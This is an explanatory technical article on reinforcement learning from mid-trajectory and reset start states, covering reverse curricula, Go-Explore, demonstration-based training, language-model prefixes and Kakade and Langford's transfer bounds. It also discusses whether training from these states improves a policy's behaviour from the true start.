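# Training from mid-trajectory start states and whether the learned behavior transfers to states a policy reaches itself

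## What does it mean to start training in the middle of a trajectory?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Each attempt normally starts at the beginning of the task, such as the opening screen of a game or a question with no answer written yet. But a programmer can also start training partway through, by restoring a saved game, placing a simulated robot in mid-stride, or writing the first half of an answer for a language model to finish. This can make a hard task learnable, but the learned behavior may not carry over to actual use, where the system has to get through the earlier part by itself.

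### States, policies and starts

OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory guide, defines a *state* as a complete description of the world at one moment. For a simulated robot, that might be the angle and velocity of every joint. An *action* is whatever the learner does next. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, usually at random according to a probability for each possible action. Today the policy is nearly always a neural network, a function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. The *reward* is the score, which may come at every step or only at the end. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from the start of a task to its end, and a *rollout* is one trajectory, or the rest of one, sampled from the current policy.

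The *start distribution* gives the probability that a trajectory begins in each state. In a maze with one entrance, all the probability is on the entrance square. If a robot begins in slightly varying poses, the probability is spread over those poses. If ρ is the task's start distribution and π is a policy, then J(π; ρ) is the average total reward π earns when it starts from a state drawn from ρ. Ordinary training looks for the policy that maximizes J(π; ρ).

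How often a policy, acting from the true start, finds itself in each state is its *visitation distribution*. Behind it lies a piece of bookkeeping. For any state s, the expected number of visits in one attempt is

visits(s) = start(s) + Σ visits(s′) · π(a | s′) · p(s | s′, a)

Here start(s) is the probability of beginning in s, the sum runs over every earlier state s′ and action a, and p is the probability that a leads from s′ to s. The system can therefore begin in a state or arrive there from another one. A *reset*, which places the system directly in a chosen state, adds to the start term. In a maze with one entrance, the start term is zero for every other square once the resets stop, so the system can reach those squares only by moving there from another square.

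Experience is *on-policy* if the current policy produced it and *off-policy* if anything else did, such as a person, another program or an older version of the same policy. When training starts in the middle of a trajectory, the beginning is often off-policy and the continuation on-policy.

### The same terms for language models and agents

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Hista and Numca* (2026) describes the usual way to frame this as reinforcement learning. The state is all the text so far, including the developer's instructions and the user's prompt, and the action is the next token. The next state is always the current text plus that token, and the reward comes only when the answer ends. The set of training prompts then determines the start distribution, as *CPGD* (2025) notes. *CPGD* also describes a coarser convention that treats the whole response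 as one action, which ends the episode. A trajectory has no middle under that convention, so everything below assumes the token-by-token one.

For an agent with tools, the state includes more than the text of the conversation. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formally describes such an agent as choosing between plain text and actions that query or change something outside the conversation, and as observing only part of the resulting world. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state of an agent that writes software as both the environment, meaning the entire file system, and the context, meaning the text the agent has retained. A reset has to restore both from the same moment. If it restores only the conversation, the text may record that a software package is installed when the package is not on the disk.

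Resetting to the middle of a plain written answer takes almost no work, since pasting in the text restores the whole state. Other settings take more care. According to *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), an Atari game needs the emulator's internal state and the recent screen images that the policy takes as input. A simulated robot hand needs joint positions and velocities, the random seed that placed the objects, and facts about the task, such as whether contact has already occurred. Liu and colleagues save the disk after every agent turn and forbid background processes, so that no important state is held only in memory. Web browsers do hold state in memory, and *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes saving that too. But its before-and-after checks cannot guarantee that a restored session will continue identically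 when outside services are involved.

Physical robots are much harder to reset. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) observe in *Leave no Trace* that a person often has to return the robot even to its ordinary starting position. Easy resets to arbitrary states are mostly limited to simulators and software.

### Natural, replayed and injected states

A *natural state* is one the current policy reaches by its own actions from the true start. A *replayed state* is one that the policy, or an earlier version of it, reached and that the trainer later restores as a starting point. An *injected state* comes from something other than the policy.

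| Setting | Natural | Replayed | Injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | A junction the policy has just walked to from the entrance | A junction it walked to in an earlier attempt, restored from a save | A square beside the exit, chosen by an engineer |
| Walking robot (simulated) | A stumble during the policy's own walk | The joint angles and velocities of an earlier stumble, loaded again | A mid-stride pose from a different controller |
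| Half-written answer | The paragraph the model has just written | A paragraph from one of its earlier attempts at the question | A paragraph by a teacher or another model |

In *Exploring Restart Distributions*, Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues (2018) used replayed states. For two simulated bodies, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, they kept a memory of 20,000 recent states and took a tenth of all training steps from restarts in those states. Each restart ran for only 10 steps, while an ordinary attempt could run for up to 1,000. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) used injected states, restarting an Atari game from moments in a recording of their own play.

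A policy may be unlikely to return to a state it once reached. For example, an improved policy may no longer make a stumble that was saved early in training. In language models, a return can be far less likely still. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took mathematics problems that a model had failed in all of 512 attempts, kept sampling from the same model until it produced one correct solution, and began later training from the first part of that solution. Strictly speaking, these are replayed states, since the starting version of the policy wrote them. But the policy would almost never write them again, and the paper calls them very off-policy. The same researchers also gave a Llama model the beginnings of solutions by Qwen, a model from a different family, and those states were fully injected.

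Liu and colleagues resume a coding agent's failed attempts from saved points, which are replayed states. The case is borderline when all the first attempts at a task have failed, because the model then also reads the test results and writes a corrective first step for the new branch. The agent does the rest without that feedback, from a state it might not have reached unaided.

### A corridor of twenty choices

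A small example shows why it can help to start training in the middle of a trajectory. Suppose a corridor has 20 doors in a row, each with two handles. One handle opens the door and the other ends the attempt. The only reward is behind the last door. A policy that picks handles at random succeeds with probability 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. Until the first success, every attempt scores zero, so the reward doesn't distinguish an attempt that ended at door 19 from one that ended at door 1.

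If each attempt starts in front of door 20 instead, a random pull succeeds half the time, so the first success takes two attempts on average. Once the policy has learned that handle, the start moves back to door 19. The policy already knows door 20's handle and has to guess only door 19's, which again takes two attempts on average. If the learner needs only one success to remember a handle, the whole corridor takes about 40 attempts and 230 pulls on average. Starting from door 1 each time takes about two million pulls before the first reward.

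Salimans and Chen ran essentially this experiment on a problem known as the blind cliff walk, using a standard learning algorithm that needs more than one success per step. Training time grew with the square of the corridor's length when they moved the start back from the end, and exponentially when every attempt began at the beginning. Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game in their title, has the same structure on a larger scale, and random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar reason for starting robots near the goal in tasks such as fitting a ring onto a peg.

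Language models stall in the same way. A common training method samples a group of answers to one question and credits each answer with its reward minus the group's average. If every answer fails, the rewards and their average are all zero, so the update is zero too. At the corridor's odds, all 64 attempts in a group would fail 99.994% of the time. The corridor spreads difficulty evenly, though, while the difficulty of a real problem may be concentrated in one step. Setlur and colleagues plotted the success rate on five problems against the length of the supplied beginning. The rate stayed near zero until the text reached a decisive step, such as naming the right lemma, and then jumped.

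Starting in the middle of a trajectory also saves time. An attempt at a large programming task can take hours, and starting over repeats the reading and setup that already went right. Liu and colleagues report that branching from saved points cut the time per training step by 39.5%. Their 27-billion-parameter model then solved 84.3% of the tasks in one hard benchmark, compared with 74.5% after standard training on the same material.

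### What has to transfer

The symbol μ denotes the training start distribution when it differs from ρ. Training then raises J(π; μ), but the policy's performance in use is J(π; ρ). Florensa et al. and Tavakoli et al. both vary where training starts and evaluate the policy from the original start. The central question is how much training from μ improves the policy's behavior in the states it reaches itself from ρ, since its behavior in other states does not affect J(π; ρ).

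If the policy returns to exactly the state it trained on, nothing needs to transfer, but in practice exact returns are rare. Salimans and Chen found that their agent, starting from an earlier point of the demonstration, generally could not hit the later recorded states exactly, partly because its actions were random, so it had to cope with very similar states instead. It did this successfully in Montezuma's Revenge but much less well in Gravitar and Pitfall. Exact returns are even harder when the state is a long text, because the policy would have to reproduce it word for word.

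*Forward transfer* is improvement in states that the policy later reaches unaided and that are similar to those it trained from. A robot trained from one saved stumble would show forward transfer if it recovered better from a slightly different stumble of its own. *Backward transfer* is improvement at earlier states, including the true start, after training only from later ones. A model that practiced only finishing half-written proofs would show backward transfer if it also began proofs better. Setlur and colleagues call this back-generalization and report that it occurs.

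Whether forward or backward transfer can happen depends on how the policy stores what it learns. The simplest policy is a lookup table with one row per state, and as Tavakoli and colleagues note, updating one row changes no other. Suppose training in the corridor moves the start back to door 11 and stops there. The table now has the right handle for doors 11 to 20 but still picks at random for doors 1 to 10. From the true start, it succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. That is a thousandfold gain, but all of it comes from the rare attempts that happen to reach door 11. The table's choices at the first ten doors have not changed. A table can show neither forward nor backward transfer in states it never visited in training. A better score from the true start is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the policy has learned anything about the early doors.

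In a neural network the same parameters produce the action in every state, so training at door 15 can change the choice at door 3. Whether the change helps depends on what the doors have in common. If the green handle is right throughout, a network that receives the color as input may learn this from the last ten doors and pass the first ten without having practiced them. If the right handles follow no pattern, what the network learns at the last ten doors won't help it at the first ten. If green is right in the second half and wrong in the first, the network may do worse from the true start than the table with its coin tosses. Tavakoli and colleagues point out that a network usually has far fewer parameters than there are states, so greater accuracy in one state often reduces accuracy in others. Changing the start distribution changes which states get priority. They expect large networks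 to reduce this conflict but offer no guarantee. Several formal results bound the loss under stated conditions.

### Masking the supplied part

When a model continues text that someone else began, the trainer has to decide what to do with the beginning. For language models the supplied part is the *prefix*. A model's probability of writing a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, so the logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Training raises or lowers those terms according to the reward. *Loss masking* deletes the terms that belong to the prefix. For an answer of H tokens with a prefix of h, the update to the parameters is proportional to

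(reward − average reward) · Σ ∇ log π(token t | prompt and all earlier tokens), for t = h+1 to H

where ∇ marks the direction in which the parameters must move to make that token more likely. The prefix stays in the input and influences every later prediction, but no term in the sum rewards the model for writing it. Salimans and Chen did the equivalent in their game. They fed a short stretch of the demonstration through the network to set up its memory, then left that stretch out of the update.

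Supervised fine-tuning on a complete solution, by contrast, trains the model to reproduce that solution, which raises the probability of every token in it. Setlur and colleagues avoid this because the tokens are so improbable for the model that training on them directly tends to destabilize learning or narrow the range of answers the model tries. Masking also lets a trainer include an error in the prefix without training the model to make it.

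A masked update does not directly train the policy to reach the state where its training started. The policy's behavior at the beginning of the trajectory may still change, but only as a side effect of the parameters that all states share. Setlur and colleagues' full method also trains the beginning directly. For each of 1,000 problems, it uses three versions with a prefix and one without, and the update for the version without a prefix covers the model's answer from its first token.

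## How do reset-based methods choose start states and return to the real start?

Reset-based training methods need a source of start states and a way to connect those states to the task's real start. Most move the start states back in stages until training begins at the real start. Others mix in episodes from the real start throughout training, or have a policy travel to the chosen state so that no reset is needed.

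### Growing starts outward from the goal

A designer can order start states by hand. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) describes an early system that started a robot close to its goal and then moved the starting point back one step at a time, judging distance by the size of the goal in the camera image. Florensa and colleagues automated the ordering with a method they called *reverse curriculum generation*, which needs a simulator and a single example of the finished task, such as a ring already at the bottom of its peg.

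The program resets the simulator to that finished state, takes 50 random actions and saves every state along the way. It repeats this from the saved states until it has 10,000 of them, then keeps 200 at random and adds 100 older starts so that the policy doesn't forget them. The policy trains from these 300 starts for a few updates. The program then keeps only the starts from which the policy succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time, and repeats the cycle by taking new random actions from them.

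The policy gets no learning signal from starts where it always fails, as in the corridor, and has little left to improve on starts where it always succeeds. As it gets better, its success rate from the starts nearest the goal rises above 90%. The method then drops those starts, so the random walks begin farther away. When the researchers removed this filter and generated new starts from all the old ones, the policy learned more slowly, but still did better than with training on the original starts.

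Random walks avoid the physically impossible start states that random positions can produce, because they reach every state by taking actions in the simulator. Even a small direct change to one joint angle can push a robot's hand through a table. But the walks must be able to lead from the goal to the real starts and back, so the method suits tasks without major irreversible steps.

In these tasks, the true start is a region. In the ring task, the ring can start anywhere within 40 centimeters of the bottom of the peg, and the training starts spread until they cover that region. Ordinary training on the full region reached the goal in about 10% of attempts with the ring and 2% in a similar task with a key, and only when the ring was already on the peg or the key was almost in place. The reverse curriculum also solved both tasks from far away.

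Ordinary training in a simple maze failed in a different way. Sometimes the first few successes all started from one side of the goal. The policy then learned to move in the direction that had worked there from every state, even on the other side of the goal, which made it perform worse in the other states.

The test starts in the robot comparison were not fully independent of the training starts. Random joint angles mostly give impossible poses, so Florensa and colleagues built the test starts by running long random walks from the goal, much as they built the training starts. Both sets would therefore miss states that random walks rarely reach. *Adaptive Curriculum Generation from Demonstrations for Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Control* (2019) similarly argues that random actions are likely to miss difficult states, and takes its starts from a demonstration instead. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021),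 in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, add that the starts from any one round can be a biased sample, which makes the policy overfit or slows the spread of starts away from the goal.

### Moving backward through a demonstration

Salimans and Chen recorded a single demonstration of Montezuma's Revenge, using a tool that let them rewind mistakes, and scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes of play. They then trained on 1,024 copies of the game in parallel, each starting at a random moment within a short window of the recording. The window began near the end of the recording and moved a little earlier whenever at least 20% of attempts matched or beat the demonstrator's score on the rest of the game. Training is complete when the window reaches the opening screen.

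The agent first starts right in front of the game's first key, where it needs only a single jump. Later it starts halfway up the ladder to the key, then in front of a skull it must jump over, then on a rope across the room. Each time the start moves back, the policy must reach the previous start, or a state close to it, by itself. By the time the window of start states reaches the opening screen, the policy is training on natural states.

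The final policy scored 74,500, more than the demonstration, because it picked up extra diamonds. Training took two weeks on 128 GPUs, so the researchers could not measure how consistently the method works. The method also needed careful tuning, because a policy that acts too randomly makes too many mistakes to get through the whole game from the start, while one that acts too predictably stops discovering anything. For Gravitar and Pitfall, the researchers found no settings that worked for the full schedule.

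*Backplay*, published by Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues in 2018, also starts near the end of a demonstration and moves toward the beginning, but the designer fixes the schedule for each task in advance. According to Salimans and Chen, it showed promising results in single-player and multiplayer settings. They tried a fixed schedule themselves and found that Montezuma's Revenge needed the adaptive one. A fixed schedule can move the start back before the policy is ready, and the policy may then stop seeing any reward. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same backward movement to written solutions, with starts at line breaks where there are any.

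Other methods use a demonstration without a schedule. In *DeepMimic* (2018), Peng, Abbeel and colleagues trained simulated characters to reproduce motion-capture clips such as a backflip. Their *reference state initialization* starts each attempt at a random moment in the clip, with the character's pose and velocity copied from that moment. A character that starts in mid-air can learn, before it knows how to take off, that completing the rotation earns reward. In an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributes, a character that always started at the beginning of the clip never learned the backflip and only hopped backward.

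The clip's opening pose is one of the possible starts, so the policy practices from the true start throughout training. The lack of a schedule probably matters less here than in Montezuma's Revenge because the policy gets a reward at every step, and the reward is larger the closer the character stays to the clip.

### Go-Explore: finding a route first

All these methods need a finished state or a demonstration. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) produced the demonstrations automatically. They wanted to solve a problem they call *derailment*. A learner usually explores by adding random actions to its current policy, which can keep it from getting back to a promising place. If 1% of actions are random and the way back takes 500 precise actions, fewer than 1 attempt in 100 gets there without a random action. A learner can also forget how to return to one promising area while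 it explores another.

Go-Explore keeps an *archive* of the places it has seen. It shrinks each screen to 11 by 8 pixels in a few shades of gray and treats all screens that then look the same as one *cell*. For each cell, the archive stores the best route found so far as a list of button presses, a saved game state, the score and the length of the route.

The program then repeats a short loop. It picks a cell, favoring those it has seen less often, and restores the saved game. From there it presses random buttons for up to 100 steps, usually holding the same button for a while. It adds any new cell it reaches to the archive. If it finds a higher-scoring route to a known cell, or one with the same score in fewer steps, that route replaces the old one. This phase uses no neural network and trains no policy.

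Of 100 runs on Montezuma's Revenge, 57 solved the first level, after an average of 640 million frames. The researchers estimate that the same runs would have needed about 33 billion frames if the program had replayed each route from the beginning instead of restoring a saved game.

### Why a winning route fails when actions repeat at random

This phase produces a fixed list of button presses, which does not change with what is on the screen. Replaying the list works in an Atari game because the game is deterministic, so the same presses from the same start always produce the same game. But a program could then get a high score by memorizing one sequence, so researchers add randomness to the test. One way is to begin with up to 30 do-nothing actions, which puts enemies and hazards in slightly different places. Another is the *sticky action*, or random action repeat, in which the game has a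 25% chance at every step of ignoring the new action and repeating the previous one.

If a route contains 20 button changes that must each take effect on time, and each does so with probability 0.75, the probability that all of them do is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. After one late jump, the character is somewhere else or dead, and the remaining presses in the list were meant for the original position.

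A policy sees the screen, so it can react to a late jump, but it must have learned what to do in the states that follow. Salimans and Chen trained their policy in the deterministic game, where the only randomness came from the policy's own choices. When they added sticky actions to the test, the average score fell from 74,500 to about 10,000. Replacing 1% of the actions with random ones lowered it to 8,400. Up to 30 do-nothing actions at the start did little harm. The policy transferred to a game with slightly different timing, but much less to states it reached after repeated disturbances.

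### Robustification

Go-Explore's second phase, *robustification*, turns the brittle routes into a policy. It uses Salimans and Chen's backward method, but replaces the human recording with the automatically found routes and adds both kinds of randomness during training. Only 40% of attempts succeeded with a single route, while all five attempts succeeded with ten routes from separate runs. The selected policies had trained for 4.35 billion frames on average, so learning to follow a route reliably took far more play than finding one.

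A later version of the method, described in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020; published in *Nature* in 2021), also trains directly from the true start, treating the opening screen as an eleventh demonstration of length zero. Attempts from there last much longer than attempts from near the end of a route, so the program starts there less often to keep those attempts' share of the frames in balance. Some policies became better than humans before the backward schedule had reached the beginning of any real demonstration. This result doesn't isolate backward transfer, because the same policies were also practicing from the true start.

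Both papers also tried a version with some knowledge of the game. It defines cells by the character's position and room, plus the level and keys in Montezuma's Revenge. The scores below are averages for the final policies, tested from the true start with sticky actions.

| Version | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, screen image only | 43,763 | No reward found |
| 2019, with game knowledge | 666,474 | 59,494 |
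| 2020, screen image only | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| 2020, with game knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| 2020, with game knowledge, returning by a learned policy | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 |

In the 2019 result with game knowledge, the policies for Montezuma's Revenge succeeded in states far beyond the end of any route they had trained on. The demonstrations ended when the character completed level 3, but the policies solved 49.7 levels on average. Each new level required little transfer, because later levels are nearly identical to level 3 apart from the displayed score and the timing of hazards.

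In the 2020 experiments on eleven games, robustification lowered scores in some games and raised them in others. Gravitar routes averaged 13,385 points in the deterministic game, while the final policies averaged 7,588 with randomness. Scores fell from 3,074 to 2,281 in Venture and rose from 24,758 to 43,791 in Montezuma's Revenge. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute such gains to reinforcement learning being better than random exploration at fine improvements, and to the policy being able to follow the best of ten routes. The final policies beat the average human in all eleven games.

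Resetting only part of the state may have caused training to fail in Pitfall. In 2019, all five attempts to robustify full-length routes in the game failed. Many rooms look almost the same but require different actions, such as walking left in one and right in another. A policy can tell them apart if it remembers where it has been. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that the attempts may have failed because each reset started the policy in a room without the history of earlier rooms, so it had little opportunity to learn to use that memory. Shorter routes did work, and the resulting policies averaged 59,494 points, more than the best demonstration.

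The approach also worked outside Atari, in a simulated task where a robot arm had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. A standard learning algorithm found no reward in a billion frames, while robustification succeeded in 198 of 200 runs. Hard exploration problems can also be solved without resets. Agent57, another Atari system from 2020, beat human scores on the same eleven games this way, although its test had no sticky actions. Go-Explore scored higher on seven of the eleven.

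### Reaching the start state without a reset

Resets can also lead to routes that further training can't make reliable. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a robot that has to cross a busy highway, with a footbridge some distance away. Suppose there are ten lanes and the robot gets across each one safely half the time. If the program saves the game after every lane, it needs about 20 single-lane attempts to reach the other side. Without saves, a robot starting at the curb gets across about once in 1,024 attempts. Unlike in the corridor of doors, where the policy could learn which handle was right, the robot may not be able to observe anything that would help it learn to cross safely. The direct route also replaces the footbridge route in the archive because it is shorter.

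The researchers did not find this to be a major obstacle in their games, but they also built a version of Go-Explore that avoids it by using a policy to return to the chosen cell. The policy receives the next cell on the stored route as an extra input. It earns one point for reaching that cell or any of the nine after it, and three points for reaching the last one. It then explores, half the time by taking random actions and half the time by choosing new cells as its own goals. The policy eventually found about four times as many new cells by choosing goals as by acting randomly, because it could reuse skills it had already learned.

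This version faces randomness throughout training and reaches every exploration start by its own actions. If it crosses the highway by luck, it has no saved position to continue from. Its scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall were well above the average human's but far below those of the reset version with the same game knowledge. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because attempts at Montezuma's Revenge ended at the first death to avoid a bug in the game software, and scores in both games were still rising when training stopped.

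A second policy can bring the learner to the middle of the task, so no reset to that point is needed. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues let a *guide policy*, which might come from earlier training on demonstrations, act for the first part of each attempt before the learner takes over and finishes. As the learner improves, the guide hands over earlier, until the learner acts alone from the true start. The handover states are injected, since another policy produced them, but each lies at the end of an actual path from the true start. DAgger uses the opposite order of control, with an expert labeling the states that the learner reaches.

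### Restarting from the policy's own past

Tavakoli and colleagues needed neither a demonstration nor a known goal for their restarts. Most training steps still came from ordinary attempts that began at the true start, so they didn't need a schedule for moving training back to it.

They tested three ways to choose among saved states. The simplest gives every recent state the same chance. The second favors states where the outcome was surprising. It relies on a value function v, which predicts the future reward from each state, and measures the error after one step:

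δ = r + γ · v(s′) − v(s)

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and γ is a factor that gives later rewards slightly less weight. A state's chance of being chosen is roughly proportional to |δ|^0.4, so a state with ten times the error is chosen about 2.5 times as often. Both this method and choosing states with equal chance helped a little on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and considerably more on Humanoid, a harder body to control. The equal-chance method did better of the two on Humanoid and slightly worse on HalfCheetah.

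The third way, meant for tasks where reward is rare, is to save the highest-scoring attempts and restart from random states within them. This could fill the memory with copies of one easy success, so the program groups each restarted attempt with the original it came from and limits the size of the group. On a task in which a robot arm throws a ball at a target, all 42 runs with restarts learned to hit it almost half the time. Without restarts, 80% of runs learned nothing useful. But the researchers included only runs in which the ball had hit the target by chance within the first 50,000 steps, which happened in about one run in ten. The experiment shows that restarts help a policy learn from a rare success, but it does not show whether they help it find the first one.

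Trudeau and Bowling (2023) applied the idea to board games in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself, using a neural network to guide a search through possible moves, and its games normally begin at the opening position. Their variant, *Go-Exploit*, starts games from positions saved from earlier games or searches. The learner sees more varied positions, and when a game starts near its end, the learner soon finds out who wins from there. In Connect Four and 9-by-9 Go, Go-Exploit learned more than ordinary AlphaZero from the same amount of play. Resetting to a board position is easy because it requires only the rules of the game.

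### Designing contact states for robots

Robotics researchers are still working on how to choose good start states. *Combining Constrained Sampling and Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation* (Toussaint, Braun and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots to move objects with any part of an arm or hand. In useful start states, the robot, the object and the surroundings touch in particular ways, and dropping objects at random rarely produces such states.

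The researchers instead specified the conditions such a state must meet. No two bodies may overlap, certain pairs must touch, the contact forces must stay within friction limits, and the forces on the object must balance gravity. A solver starts from a random arrangement and searches for the nearest one that meets all the conditions. Repeating this many times produces a library of states that serve as both starts and goals.

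A random start may still be too far from a random goal, so the method also moves the start closer. For a start s and a goal g from the library, the program computes a point between them,

t · s + (1 − t) · g

and resets to the library state nearest to that point. The last step is important because halfway between two valid arrangements, the hand might be inside the object. With t = 0 the robot starts at the goal, and with t = 1 it starts at s. The program picks t at random between zero and a limit that rises to 1 during the first part of training.

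In one task, a robot arm has to move a ball to a given position. Averaged over five runs, the final policies succeeded 5% of the time when starts and goals both came from random drops, 53% with library states, and 93% with both library states and the moving-start schedule. The schedule also reduced the standard deviation between runs from about 26 percentage points to 3. On an easier task, in which a freely moving sphere pushes the ball, the library alone gave 96% success and the schedule added only one percentage point.

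Here too, the same tool generates the training starts and defines the true start distribution. The stated goal is to move between any two states in the library. The high success rates therefore apply to a robot that begins in one of those balanced poses, not to one that begins with an object already falling or sliding.

### The methods side by side

Almost all of these methods train from the true start at some stage. Their final scores measure the complete procedure, so we cannot tell from them how much training on later states alone would have improved a policy's early behavior.

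| Method | Source of start states | Simulator needed? | Does training end at the true start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse curriculum generation | Random walks from a finished state | Yes | Yes, when the starts cover the whole start region |
| Salimans and Chen's backward method | One human recording | Yes | Yes, at a pace set by the policy's success |
| Backplay | A demonstration | Yes | Yes, on a fixed timetable |
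| DeepMimic | Random moments of a motion clip | Yes | No schedule; the opening pose is one of the starts |
| Go-Explore with resets | An archive of cells, then routes found through it | Yes | Yes, in robustification |
| Go-Explore with a learned return | Archive cells that the policy travels to | No | Every attempt begins there |
| Exploring Restart Distributions | The policy's own recent or best states | Yes | No schedule; 90% of steps come from ordinary attempts |
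| Jump-start RL | States where a guide policy hands over | No | Yes, when the guide no longer acts |
| Go-Exploit | Positions from earlier games and searches | Only the rules of the game | No schedule leading back to the opening |
| Toussaint and colleagues' method | A solver for balanced contact states | Yes | Starts spread over the full range but remain weighted toward the goal |

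## What does theory guarantee about transfer to the states a policy reaches?

Theory guarantees that a policy will perform well from the true start if the training starts cover the states that an optimal policy visits and no other policy could do much better in the states that training reaches. Kakade and Langford (2002) expressed this as a formula in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers have since worked out what else a learner needs to find such a policy from a reasonable amount of experience.

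### The performance difference lemma

The formula depends on a way of comparing two policies. Let V(s) be the average reward that the current policy π earns from state s onward. The *advantage* A(s, a) is how much more than V(s) π would earn on average by taking action a once in s and then returning to its usual behavior. A positive advantage therefore means that π makes a mistake in s, which it could correct by choosing a.

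Kakade and Langford multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ is below 1, and multiply the total by 1 − γ to keep it on the scale of a single reward. They weight visits in the same way, so d(s; π, ρ) is the discounted share of time that π spends in s when it starts from ρ. For any other policy π′, the *performance difference lemma* is

J(π′; ρ) − J(π; ρ) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ d(s; π′, ρ) · π′(a | s) · A(s, a)

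where the sum runs over all states and actions. In words, π′ beats π by the total advantage of the actions π′ takes, added up over the states π′ visits. The advantages belong to the old policy and the visits to the new one.

We can see why by tracking V, the value of the old policy π, along a trajectory of π′. At each step, the reward plus the change in V equals, on average, the advantage of the action taken. When we add up the steps, the intermediate values of V cancel, leaving the total reward of π′ minus the value of π at the start.

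A corridor with only two doors and no discounting shows the arithmetic. A policy that picks handles at random succeeds with probability 1/4 from door 1 and 1/2 from door 2. The right handle at door 1 raises its chance of success from 1/4 to 1/2, an advantage of 1/4. The right handle at door 2 raises it from 1/2 to 1, an advantage of 1/2. A policy that always picks correctly has both advantages, and their sum of 3/4 equals the difference between its success rate of 1 and the random policy's 1/4.

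Ordinary training weights mistakes by how often the current policy visits each state. A mistake in a state it rarely visits has little effect on training, even if a better policy would go there often. Kakade and Langford give an example with two states, where the policy at first spends 20% of its time in the second. Learning in the first state makes the policy stay there more, so its share of time in the second drops as low as one in ten million. The policy's reward hardly improves for a very long time.

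### From the training starts to the true start

Now suppose that training has started from μ and has left little to improve. Let ε be the average, over the states that training reaches, of the largest advantage available in each:

ε = Σ d(s; π, μ) · max A(s, a)

The maximum is over actions. To bound the loss from the true start, apply the lemma with an optimal policy π* as the new policy. In each state, the average advantage of π*'s actions is at most the largest advantage, so we can put the maximum in its place. We then multiply and divide each term by d(s; π, μ) and take the largest ratio out of the sum. This gives

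J(π*; ρ) − J(π; ρ) ≤ ε/(1 − γ) · max [d(s; π*, ρ) / d(s; π, μ)]

with the maximum now over states. The denominator still depends on what π does after each reset. But the first step of every training trajectory carries a weight of 1 − γ, and its state comes from μ, so d(s; π, μ) is at least (1 − γ) · μ(s). Substituting this gives Kakade and Langford's bound:

J(π*; ρ) − J(π; ρ) ≤ ε/(1 − γ)² · max [d(s; π*, ρ) / μ(s)]

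The last factor is the *distribution mismatch coefficient*, the largest ratio, over all states, of the optimal policy's visitation probability to the probability under the training start distribution μ. It equals 1 if the two distributions match and is infinite if the optimal policy visits any state that has zero probability under μ.

For example, let γ be 0.9, let rewards run from 0 to 1, and suppose the task has a single true start that the policy never revisits. The first step has a weight of 1 − γ, so the true start accounts for 10% of the optimal policy's discounted visits. If it accounts for only 0.1% of training starts, the ratio is 100. Now suppose the policy is perfect everywhere except at the true start, where a mistake lowers its return by 0.1. The average loss over μ is 0.0001, which looks negligible. The average over the optimal policy's visits is 0.01, and multiplying it by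 the lemma's factor of 10 gives the actual loss of 0.1. The bound also gives 0.1, so it is not pessimistic in this case.

The lookup table trained only at doors 11 to 20 is an extreme case. It makes no mistakes in the states training reaches, so ε is zero. But the optimal policy also passes doors 1 to 10, where μ is zero, so the coefficient is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Methods that finish by training from the true start, or keep including it among the start states, avoid this particular failure.

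### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford also gave an algorithm for making ε small, *conservative policy iteration*:

1. Find a policy π′ whose actions have a high average advantage over the states that π reaches from μ. A standard method for fitting a function to data can do this.
2. Estimate that average advantage with fresh rollouts from μ.
3. If it is small, stop and keep π.
4. Otherwise, switch to a mixture that follows π′ with a small probability α at each step and π the rest of the time. Then return to the first step.

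The mixture makes the method conservative. The advantages measure the effect of changing one action and then following the old policy. If π′ replaced the old policy entirely, it could reach states where its choices are poor. With a small α, the new policy mostly visits the same states as the old one. If the average advantage is A and the largest possible reward is R, a suitable α guarantees an improvement of at least A²/(8R).

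For a chosen tolerance ε, the algorithm stops after at most 72R²/ε² rounds, regardless of the number of states, and leaves an average advantage below 2ε. The constants are far too large for planning a training run. With γ = 0.99, a mismatch coefficient of 100 and rewards up to 1, guaranteeing a policy within 0.01 of optimal could take up to about 3 × 10¹⁸ rounds.

Each round improves J(π; μ), the policy's performance from start states drawn from μ, but its performance from the true start can fall. Kakade and Langford show no general way to improve both in every round, and suggest mixing some true starts into μ. Tavakoli and colleagues' restart method uses a similar mixture, weighted heavily toward true starts, with 90% of steps coming from ordinary attempts.

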